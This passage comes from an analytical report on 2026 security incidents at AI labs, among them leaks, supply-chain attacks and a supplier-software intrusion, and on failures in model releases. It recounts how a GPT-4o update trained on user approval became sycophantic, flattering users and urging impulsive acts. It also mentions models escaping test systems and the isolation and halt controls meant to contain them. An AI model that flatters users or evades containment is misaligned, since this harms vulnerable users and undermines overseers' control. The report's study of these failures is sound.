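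| Model weights | Hashes and signatures of published weights | Whether the tested weights match those on the servers, and the training records | Verify the hashes each time a server loads the model |

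## Would outside review have caught the leaks and compromised software?

An auditor who had read TanStack's build settings in time could have found the fault that let the attacker in. Seven other failures from 2026 can help show whether outside review would catch problems more generally. Five were at Anthropic or OpenAI, and two were at LiteLLM, the library that connects programs to AI models.

A check could have caught a fault beforehand by finding the weakness that let the damage in, such as a leaked key that still worked. It did not have to predict which library an attacker would take over next, which no audit could have done. A company's own staff could have found some of these weaknesses through a routine internal check that was automated or took about an hour. Others might have needed an outside audit based on first-hand evidence, at about AAL-2.

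### Two leaks at Anthropic in one week

On March 26, 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that unpublished files from Anthropic's website had been publicly accessible. Fortune (2026) credits her with discovering the exposure. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Unreleased Claude Mythos Might Be The Most Advanced AI Model Yet*, a configuration error in the company's content management system, the software staff use to edit the website, left nearly 3,000 documents in a publicly searchable store. One was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not yet released and that the draft described as an unprecedented cybersecurity risk.

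The error seems to have been a bad default setting. According to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks 'Claude Mythos'*, a summary of Fortune's reporting, the system made every uploaded file public unless someone switched it to private. Anthropic closed the store on the evening after Fortune contacted it.

Staff could have found the problem by trying to open the files from a computer that wasn't logged in. An auditor wouldn't have needed privileged access, since a reporter found the files without it. But an auditor hired to examine models and release pipelines could easily have ignored the software behind the company blog, so an audit would have helped only if its scope had been unusually wide.

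Five days later, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had published the source code of Claude Code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, version 2.1.88 on npm contained a source map, a debugging file that links a program's compressed code back to the code its engineers wrote. The map pointed to a complete copy of the source that anyone could download from Anthropic's cloud storage. The copy contained about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines, and within hours people had reposted it on GitHub.

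This leak happened because Anthropic mistakenly included the source map in the package and left the storage that held the source open to the public. Open storage had also caused the earlier leak, so regularly scanning Anthropic's storage for public access might have caught both leaks.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Programmers disagreed about how much the leak mattered. Some pointed out that the compressed code had always been in the package, with its prompts readable. Others thought the original code, with its comments and variable names, would help attackers get around the tool's defences against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that an AI model will read.

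Accounts also differ on how the leak happened. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, quoted Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, who thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed them. Anthropic's account is arguably more worrying, because if staff followed the procedure and the source code still went out, the procedure either had no effective check on the package's contents or had one that failed.

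Anthropic had also made this mistake before. Nolan reported that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, and Anthropic then withdrew it. InfoQ reported that earlier versions in 2025 had contained full source maps, and that the March leak was reportedly the third of its kind. The exact number of leaks is uncertain, but the fault was very probably the same each time.

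Any of three routine steps would have stopped the leak: an approved list of files, a rule excluding source maps, or a dry run before publication. Google already asks staff who change Gemini CLI's packaging to do a dry run. Anthropic's build tool, Bun, makes source maps by default, so the risk was predictable. An outside auditor would probably have caught this one too, because anyone who had read about the February 2025 leak would have asked to see the control meant to prevent a repeat.

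### OpenAI replaces its certificates twice

An attacker published the malicious versions of Axios on the same day as the Claude Code leak. Claude Code depends on Axios, and InfoQ warned that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code during a period of about three hours might have installed the malware too. The malware also reached OpenAI's release pipeline.

According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), a workflow that signs the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. The applications included ChatGPT, the Codex coding tools and the Atlas browser. The workflow had access to a signing certificate and to the credentials for notarization, Apple's automatic malware scan, which Mac software needs to open without a warning. Someone who stole the certificate and credentials could have made malware look like a genuine OpenAI product.

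OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not captured the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. It still treated the certificate as stolen. It hired an outside forensics firm, released new versions of the applications signed with a new certificate, and blocked new notarizations under the old one. It told the public on April 10, ten days after the event, and gave users until May 8 to update.

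OpenAI blamed two settings in the workflow. The workflow referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a label that the component's owner can move to new code at any time, instead of a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. The workflow also had no minimum age for new packages, so it accepted a version of Axios that was at most a few hours old. A one-day minimum would have blocked that version.

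Either kind of check would very likely have found this beforehand. A simple script can list every workflow that uses floating tags, and staff could have started with the few that touch a signing key. An outside auditor would have had good reason to start there too. The auditor could have reported that a job with access to OpenAI's certificate would run whatever code its suppliers had most recently published, even without knowing that Axios was about to be compromised.

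The TanStack attack followed on May 11. The malware infected two employees' devices and used the employees' access to reach a limited set of internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). It stole what OpenAI describes as limited credential material. The repositories also contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's applications on Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android. OpenAI doesn't say whether the attackers took these, but it replaced them all and disclosed the attack on May 13.

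Mac users therefore had to update by June 12, five weeks after the previous deadline. OpenAI was now retiring the certificate it had issued because of Axios.

After the Axios attack, OpenAI began phasing in two sensible protections, a minimum age for new packages and software to check where packages came from. Forty-one days after the attack, the two devices still did not have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. Changing the settings on thousands of machines takes time, and OpenAI hasn't published how many still lacked them, so the pace is hard to judge. The order is easier to criticise, because ranking the unprotected devices by what their owners could reach would have put those of people with access to signing certificates near the top.

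An annual audit would probably have missed the two devices, because it was unlikely to fall within those six weeks. Brundage and colleagues want a serious incident to prompt a new review, and under that rule an auditor might have pressed OpenAI to protect its riskiest machines first. But an auditor who asked where the signing keys were would probably have found the certificates in code repositories that ordinary employees could open, and the question would have been just as useful a year earlier.

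### LiteLLM before and after an outside audit

LiteLLM is much smaller than a frontier lab, but a fault there can affect many AI companies at once. The company estimates that malicious versions of its software were available for about 40 minutes on March 24, 2026. LiteLLM (2026) attributed them to a compromised copy of Trivy, a tool that developers run to find known security flaws in their software. Trend Micro describes a wider campaign in which a criminal group called TeamPCP gained access through security tools.

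Auditors would normally count a scanner in the build as a sign of good practice. To catch the weakness, an auditor would have had to ask what the scanner could access if it were compromised. Some would have asked, but most might not have. No one's controls detected the attack once it was under way, either. According to Halborn (2026), a security company, people noticed because a flaw in the malware made copies of a process multiply until a computer crashed. TanStack's attacker had also broken something by accident. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

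LiteLLM then did much of what advocates of outside review would recommend. It brought in a security firm, Veria Labs, which independently checked the last 20 versions for signs of tampering and began auditing the LiteLLM proxy, the server program that passes requests to AI models. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, announced fixes for several flaws, one of them critical, and a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting more. LiteLLM also built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger approval gates (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026).

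Seven months after the first attack, LiteLLM published malware again. The chain of events began on May 27, when someone at the company accidentally put a configuration file on GitHub. It contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes what followed:

- Staff quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.
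- On October 10, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub access token with an owner's full permissions.
- The attacker used that token to steal the tokens of two engineers.
- On October 21, the attacker overrode the branch protection, pointed the release pipeline at a lookalike repository and published version 1.107.0.

A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from a special account that works only on a physical device in the office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. In *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM's leaders later acknowledged that their own pipeline had built, signed and published the malware.

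Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reported the release within half an hour, and PyPI blocked it 77 minutes after the report. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the cloud security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often fetch the same package many times, so the number of downloads is not the number of victims. But within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

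An outside audit came between the two attacks and did not prevent the second. That reflects the audit's scope and timing more than the auditors' skill. The announced audit covered the proxy, but the attacker got in through a separate tool and then changed the release process. The key also leaked after the spring fixes, so even a perfect audit in April would not have found it.

An internal check would have taken little effort. Someone other than the person responsible for cancelling the keys could have tried each one to confirm that it no longer worked. An auditor who reviewed permissions during the summer might have questioned why an agent platform held a token with an owner's powers. The relaxed approval rule was only days old, so only continuous monitoring would have caught it.

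### Cathedral enters Anthropic's business systems

The last case began as a test by Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency. Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for flaws, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and the story became public on October 26, 2026.

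According to Cathedral, its agents got into Anthropic's systems within 12 hours by exploiting flaws in software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, personnel and administrative work. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral argued that flaws in everyday office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and said it had kept its access to a minimum.

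Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems and had not touched customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It said Cathedral had turned to the business software only after failing for days to break into Anthropic's own. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's reporting, says Anthropic acknowledged that the systems held some business contacts and basic user account records. Anthropic informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules, and not disclosing everything it had done.

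The two accounts of the timing can both be true if Cathedral began counting when it turned to the business software. Both companies also benefit from their own version. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, so a quick break-in at a famous lab is good advertising. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors value the company at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies are customers. Anthropic would like customers to believe that little happened.

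Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's request and thought the findings were significant. According to 凤凰网, he called the risk from connecting outside applications to company systems a widespread and difficult problem, but said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. That seems a fair reading of the facts both sides accept.

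This is the only one of the seven cases in which invited outside review demonstrably found the fault. The review worked because Cathedral attacked the systems. An auditor who read Anthropic's supplier contracts and collected the suppliers' security certificates might well have approved every supplier. An internal team could have run the same kind of attack, but it would have needed to treat office software as a serious target, and even Cathedral tried Anthropic's own software first.

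### Sorting the seven cases

The first column gives the date of each exposure or attack, except for Cathedral's test, for which it gives the date the test became public. The last column gives a judgement about each fault, made with the cause already known.

| Case in 2026 | Cause | Who found it | Time to disclosure | Harm found | Repair | Likely to have caught it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
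| Anthropic's unpublished files, March 26 | Website store open to the public | Fortune's reporter | Same day, by Fortune | Details of an unreleased model became public | Closed the store | Internal check; an audit only if it covered the website |
| Claude Code source, March 31 | Source map in the package; source in open storage | Chaofan Shou | Same day, by Shou | Wide copying of the source; no customer data, says Anthropic | Withdrew the release; promised new measures | Internal check or audit |
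| OpenAI and Axios, March 31 | Signing job accepted brand-new outside code | OpenAI | 10 days | Certificate at risk; no misuse found | New certificate; corrected settings | Internal check or audit |
| OpenAI and TanStack, May 11 | Two devices without the new settings; certificates in code repositories | OpenAI | 2 days | Theft of some credentials; no misuse found | New certificates and credentials | Internal check for the devices; audit for the certificates |
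| LiteLLM, March 24 | Compromised security scanner | Outside user, after a crash | About a day | At least 47,000 downloads, by FutureSearch's count | New pipeline; outside audit | Possibly an audit; neither with confidence |
| LiteLLM, October 21 | Leaked key that nobody cancelled; relaxed approval rule | Lidor Machluf of Upwind | Full account within 2 days | About 49,000 downloads; attacker tested stolen credentials | Cancelled tokens across its systems | Internal check |
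| Cathedral and Anthropic, October 26 | Flaws in suppliers' business software | Cathedral, though Anthropic's monitoring flagged part of it | Date of entry not public | Exposure of salaries, messages and some contacts | Cut access; disabled the software until suppliers fixed it | Outside attack test |

Routine internal checks that required no unusual expertise could probably have prevented five of the seven incidents, or at least most of the damage. This fits the trade associations' claim that a company's engineers are best placed to find its faults. But somebody outside the company found the problem first in five of the seven, which casts some doubt on the assumption that the engineers usually will find such faults.

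That comparison is unfair to the engineers in one respect, because the public record leaves out nearly all the successes of internal review. News outlets don't report it when a release manager finds a stray source map and deletes it. We therefore can't tell from the public record how often internal review fails.

An outside audit would probably have found the packaging fault, the unsafe signing job and the certificates in OpenAI's repositories. These weaknesses had been visible in settings or records for months, and one had already caused a leak. Audits seem much less effective against a rule that has just changed or a device still waiting for an update. Where an audit would have helped, it would mainly have made the company carry out a check that its own staff already knew how to do.

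Outside examiners had already assessed both labs for their SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, but they may never have looked at the blog's storage or the Mac signing job. The five failures suggest that a general security certificate is a poor substitute for an audit of the release pipeline.

Hindsight also makes these faults look easier to find than they were. An auditor at OpenAI in February 2026 would have had to review a large number of workflows, most of them harmless, and could not have known that Axios would matter in March. The auditor's report might have listed the floating tag as item 60 of 90. The slow rollout after Axios gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI would then have fixed it in time.

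### Similar faults at Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Both labs in the table are American companies that journalists watch closely. Comparable failures have occurred elsewhere in the industry, and a few from 2025 had very similar causes.

In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese lab DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a key on GitHub that gave access to private models, some of them tuned for SpaceX and Tesla. The security company GitGuardian warned the employee on March 2, 2025, but the key still worked on April 30. A year later, LiteLLM made the same mistake, and the results were worse.

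Google's case resembles Cathedral's, except that the intruders were criminals. In June 2025 they got into a customer database that Google kept on Salesforce and took business names and contact details. A researcher found that Meta's chatbot would show other people's prompts and answers to anyone who changed a number in a request. Meta fixed the flaw in January 2025 and paid the researcher a reward.

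Outsiders found three of these four faults, and simple internal checks could have caught at least the open database and the live key. Four examples are too few to rank the companies, though. No public register lists every incident of this kind, so a count by company would mostly reflect which companies had disclosed the most and which ones researchers had chosen to examine.

### Whether labs are worse than other software companies

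The Axios and TanStack attacks hit many kinds of companies. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines and that Wiz saw the malicious version run in 3% of affected environments. Experts attribute the Axios attack to a North Korean group known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency, and the group may not have been targeting OpenAI.

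Nobody can show that labs are worse than other companies without knowing how many similar firms ran the malicious version and how many had settings that blocked it. Nobody has published such figures for labs. OpenAI looks careless partly because it explained which two settings were wrong. A company that ran the same malware and quietly cancelled its certificate would not appear in the record. Labs may also disclose more than average for practical reasons, since OpenAI could hardly make every Mac user reinstall ChatGPT without explaining why.

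The same gaps in the record can make the harm look smaller than it was. A finding of "no evidence of misuse" is strong only if the company would have seen the evidence. OpenAI's finding about its Mac certificate is fairly strong because the company reviewed the notarizations made with the old certificate, and Macs by default block newly signed software that hasn't been notarized.

Anthropic's statement that it has no evidence of anyone but Cathedral exploiting the business software is weaker evidence. By its own account, its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it. If the monitoring caught only part of what one intruder did, a quieter intruder might have triggered no alert. The lack of public reports from victims is weaker evidence still. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach from LiteLLM's October release, according to Martin, even though Wiz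 saw the attacker testing stolen credentials the same day.

The record therefore gives no good reason to think that frontier labs are worse than other software companies at this kind of security. Open storage, unpinned components and forgotten keys are common faults, and LiteLLM and TanStack had versions of them too. Anthropic's repeated packaging leak and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's unfinished repair are harder to excuse, because each company had already had a warning about the exact weakness.

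The same faults can do more harm at a lab than at most companies. OpenAI's certificates authenticate programs on many computers, including coding tools that can run commands there. Anthropic's leaked draft described a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and the company stored it where a reporter could find it. None of the seven failures is known to have exposed a model's weights, but a thief could keep a copy of them permanently, whereas OpenAI could replace its certificates in a few weeks.

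## How reliable are model updates and services?

A lab can let its customers down without a leak or break-in. A routine update can make a hosted model flatter its users or write broken code, and the people who rely on it may get no notice of the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each had a failure of this kind in 2025 and later explained it, so outsiders can see which controls failed.

### From candidate model to full release

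Labs usually test a candidate model, have someone with authority sign off on it, and release it to a small share of users before everyone else. Staff then monitor the results and, if something is wrong, return users to the previous version, which is called a rollback. Software packages go through similar steps, but their tests usually have a right answer, while a model can pass every test and still behave badly in a way that nobody thought to measure.

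OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that ChatGPT updates went through that spring. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Expert testers talked with it at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and how they used it.

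Severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks, have a separate approval process. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The faulty update that month raised a different kind of problem.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since adding the model to ChatGPT in May 2024. Each update combined many small training changes that staff had tested separately.

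The last stage of training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of scoring signals rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

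The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect users' mental health and make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

The offline evaluations looked good before launch, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and had research projects on related behaviour. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model based on the good test results despite the testers' vague unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

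The A/B test and the new training signal both measured whether people liked the answers, and a flattering model does well on that measure. The test therefore gave much less independent support than it appeared to.

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the model's flattery and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollout was technically gradual, but it reached every user before OpenAI had monitored the update over a weekend.

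OpenAI then promised that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce small updates too. It hadn't announced this update because it had expected the effect to be subtle. Simon Willison (2025), an independent software developer, compared the explanation to a good postmortem of an outage.

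An outsider might have caught the gap in the tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. An auditor who asked which launch test covered each section of the specification would have found none for that one. This check would have taken a few days and required little secret information. OpenAI might still have released the update on schedule, given that it had already overruled its own testers.

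### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's failure lasted longer but degraded a smaller share of responses. The company's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a decline in the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September 2025 to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

The first began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that would let the model read much longer texts. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

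Those figures are compatible because people send many messages. If 0.8% of messages went to the wrong server at random, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the errors were clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

The second bug began on August 25 with a faulty configuration on TPUs, the Google-designed chips that run some of Claude's traffic. It occasionally caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. Anthropic rolled back the change on September 2.

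The third bug was the hardest to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating how probable each candidate is. Claude is too large for one chip, so many chips share this calculation. Some steps used more precise numbers than others, so the chips could disagree about which token was most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. They removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.

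Anthropic had most of the usual controls. It ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers do spot checks, and released new code to small "canary" groups first. The benchmarks didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A benchmark can easily miss a fault of this size. Suppose it has 500 questions and the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right. Luck alone will typically move the score by nearly two percentage points in either direction, while a fault that ruins 0.8% of the answers lowers it by less than one point. If staff run the benchmark outside the live service, a routing error might not affect it at all.

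Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from normal feedback. It began investigating in late August. Privacy controls slowed the investigation because they restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

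Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, and the fix had reached all its own platforms by September 16. The company said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient. Willison welcomed the detail but thought Anthropic's reputation for reliable service had taken "a notable hit".

Anthropic also stated that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or the time of day. Customers can't easily check this, but an auditor with access to the routing records could check it for a sample of days. The privacy rules that hindered Anthropic's engineers would also apply to the auditor, but routing records don't have to include what people wrote.

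### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's failures involved no subtle statistics. They came from edits to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

In February 2025 an xAI employee added to Grok's prompt an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. xAI let users read Grok's prompts, and it removed the line after several users spotted it.

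Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". This is a poor explanation for a failed control, because a working approval step would have stopped the edit whatever the employee's background.

In another incident three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone altered the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. This time the company did have a code review process for prompt changes, in which another engineer reads a change before it goes live, but whoever made the change circumvented it, according to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced.

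Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had reversed the change by the next day. The fault resembles a branch protection rule that administrators can bypass, which makes review of little use because the system can accept changes the reviewer hasn't seen.

xAI promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publishing prompts gives outsiders a check that they lack for most hosted models. But they can't use it to confirm that the published prompt is the one in service, and they see a bad change only after it has gone live.

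Review and monitoring don't help when the company wants the change. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the complaints that followed. An auditor might have confirmed that this edit followed the proper procedure, but few people would want an auditor to decide whether it was a good edit, because that is a dispute about what the product should do.

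### Releases held back in 2026

Release control can also mean delaying a model, as in the 2026 examples. OpenAI said it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). In August it also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

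A lab loses money when it delays a model, so these decisions are some evidence that it can put its controls ahead of commercial pressure. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published which standard GPT-6.1 Astra missed and what changed before its release. OpenAI published enough about the GPT-4o decision for outsiders to criticise it.

### What an uptime percentage counts

Companies usually express the reliability of a hosted service as uptime, the percentage of time it was available. A year has 8,760 hours, so a difference of one percentage point in annual uptime is about 88 hours.

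| Uptime over a year | Time unavailable |
|---|---|
| 99% | 87 hours 36 minutes |
| 99.5% | 43 hours 48 minutes |
| 99.9% | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes |

A company's uptime percentage depends on what it counts as an outage. If a fifth of requests fail for an hour, one company might record an hour of downtime, another might record 12 minutes, and a third might record none because most requests succeeded. A company can also report uptime for its website, API and login system separately or average them. Uptime figures can therefore be used to rank labs, or to compare them with a cloud provider, only if they are all calculated the same way.

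All three failures of 2025 could have occurred with perfect uptime, because the services kept responding to requests. A customer who measured only failed requests would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic did record its bugs on its public status page, under the title *Model output quality* (2025), and closed the entry on September 17.

Before the traffic change of August 29, the routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days. If each misrouted request counts as downtime, this is equivalent to about 4.6 hours of complete outage, more than half of what a promise of 99.9% uptime allows in a year.

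The same bug allows an unusually direct comparison with large cloud providers, because Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude. On Amazon's service, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, against 16% in the worst hour overall. On Google's, it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two bugs didn't affect either company's customers. However, the routing fix was still being rolled out to Amazon's customers after Anthropic had finished updating its own platforms. One bug in one model is also weak evidence of how often each company's service goes down altogether.

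### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI now requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The company described these reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, after a series of incidents in which its models escaped from test systems.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main controls |
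|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines without live internet access | Isolation, and monitoring of everything the model does |
| Use by staff | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Tests of the model's behaviour beforehand, misuse filters, monitoring |
| Public release | A much wider range of users and tasks | Further tests, misuse filters, investigations after release |

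日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains more fully why the controls change. OpenAI doesn't yet trust training alone to make a research model behave, so it relies mainly on isolation. It regards the move to staff use as a large change in risk because the model can then affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. Before that move, staff test whether the model tries to get around security limits and replay records of past coding work to see how it tends to act.

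During research, OpenAI's central Control Room system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which exists because those servers store each permission briefly before rechecking it. But stopping a research job is much easier than repairing a public service. The GPT-4o rollback took a day because OpenAI had to avoid causing new problems for ChatGPT users.

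For public releases, OpenAI publishes its test results, and outside parties test the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts from internal use. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse, which they can sometimes detect only by combining evidence from several accounts.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". Current models may not all have one.

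The new reviews go further than some of OpenAI's earlier rules, such as the risk assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which cover models released to outsiders but cover internal models only in some cases. But the new reviews take place when a model moves between stages, whereas the GPT-4o update, the Claude bugs and the Grok edits all changed products that the public was already using. To catch similar failures, a lab also needs a rule for changes to released products, such as OpenAI's 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block any launch.

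### Anthropic's 14-day wait, and the other labs

Anthropic's newest rule, which is an experiment, is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The wait gives staff time to find faults in a model before they use it to help build its successor. It wouldn't have helped them catch the 2025 bugs, which arose in the service that customers use.

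In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes that federal law require a longer wait for models with significantly greater capabilities. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a 14-day wait that stayed in force throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland calls the shorter wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in the practice it gives, but would prefer a period longer than 90 days.

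California's SB 53 requires written safety frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI too. The quality of the labs' safety work seems to vary a good deal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade the companies, ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its grades cover far more than releases, so they are weak evidence about whether xAI has fixed its prompt review.

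### Outages, security and contracts

Poor availability is weak evidence of poor security. A popular service can fail because it has too few chips. A company may also take a system offline to protect it, as Anthropic did with its suppliers' software after Cathedral's intrusion. And a thief who wants to copy a model's weights has good reason to avoid disrupting the service.

Pressure to avoid outages can even make security worse, as it did when Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys after an outage.

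The cause of a failure is a better indicator of security than its length. The Grok edits are evidence of a security weakness, although Grok never went down. If one employee can change a live product's instructions without approval, so can anyone who steals that employee's password. Anthropic's bugs were ordinary engineering mistakes that an intruder could have done little with, but they suggest that a small deliberate change to the service might have gone unnoticed for weeks.

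Customers can mostly deal with plain downtime through their contracts. A business can measure it, demand a refund when the service misses its target, and keep a second supplier ready. An auditor would add little to what the customer already knows.

Contracts work less well when the service stays up but its behaviour changes. A customer would have to prove that the answers had become worse without seeing the lab's records. Most chatbot users also accept standard terms they cannot negotiate. The case for outside review is stronger here, especially for changes to safety filters or to how a model responds to people in distress.

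Such a review could be fairly narrow. An AAL-2 auditor would already look at who approved changes to prompts, filters and routing, and could also ask whether anyone had objected. An auditor who asked this at OpenAI in 2025 would have found the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. Outside groups have since begun to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, assigns four of them to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

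## Did labs keep their own test systems contained?

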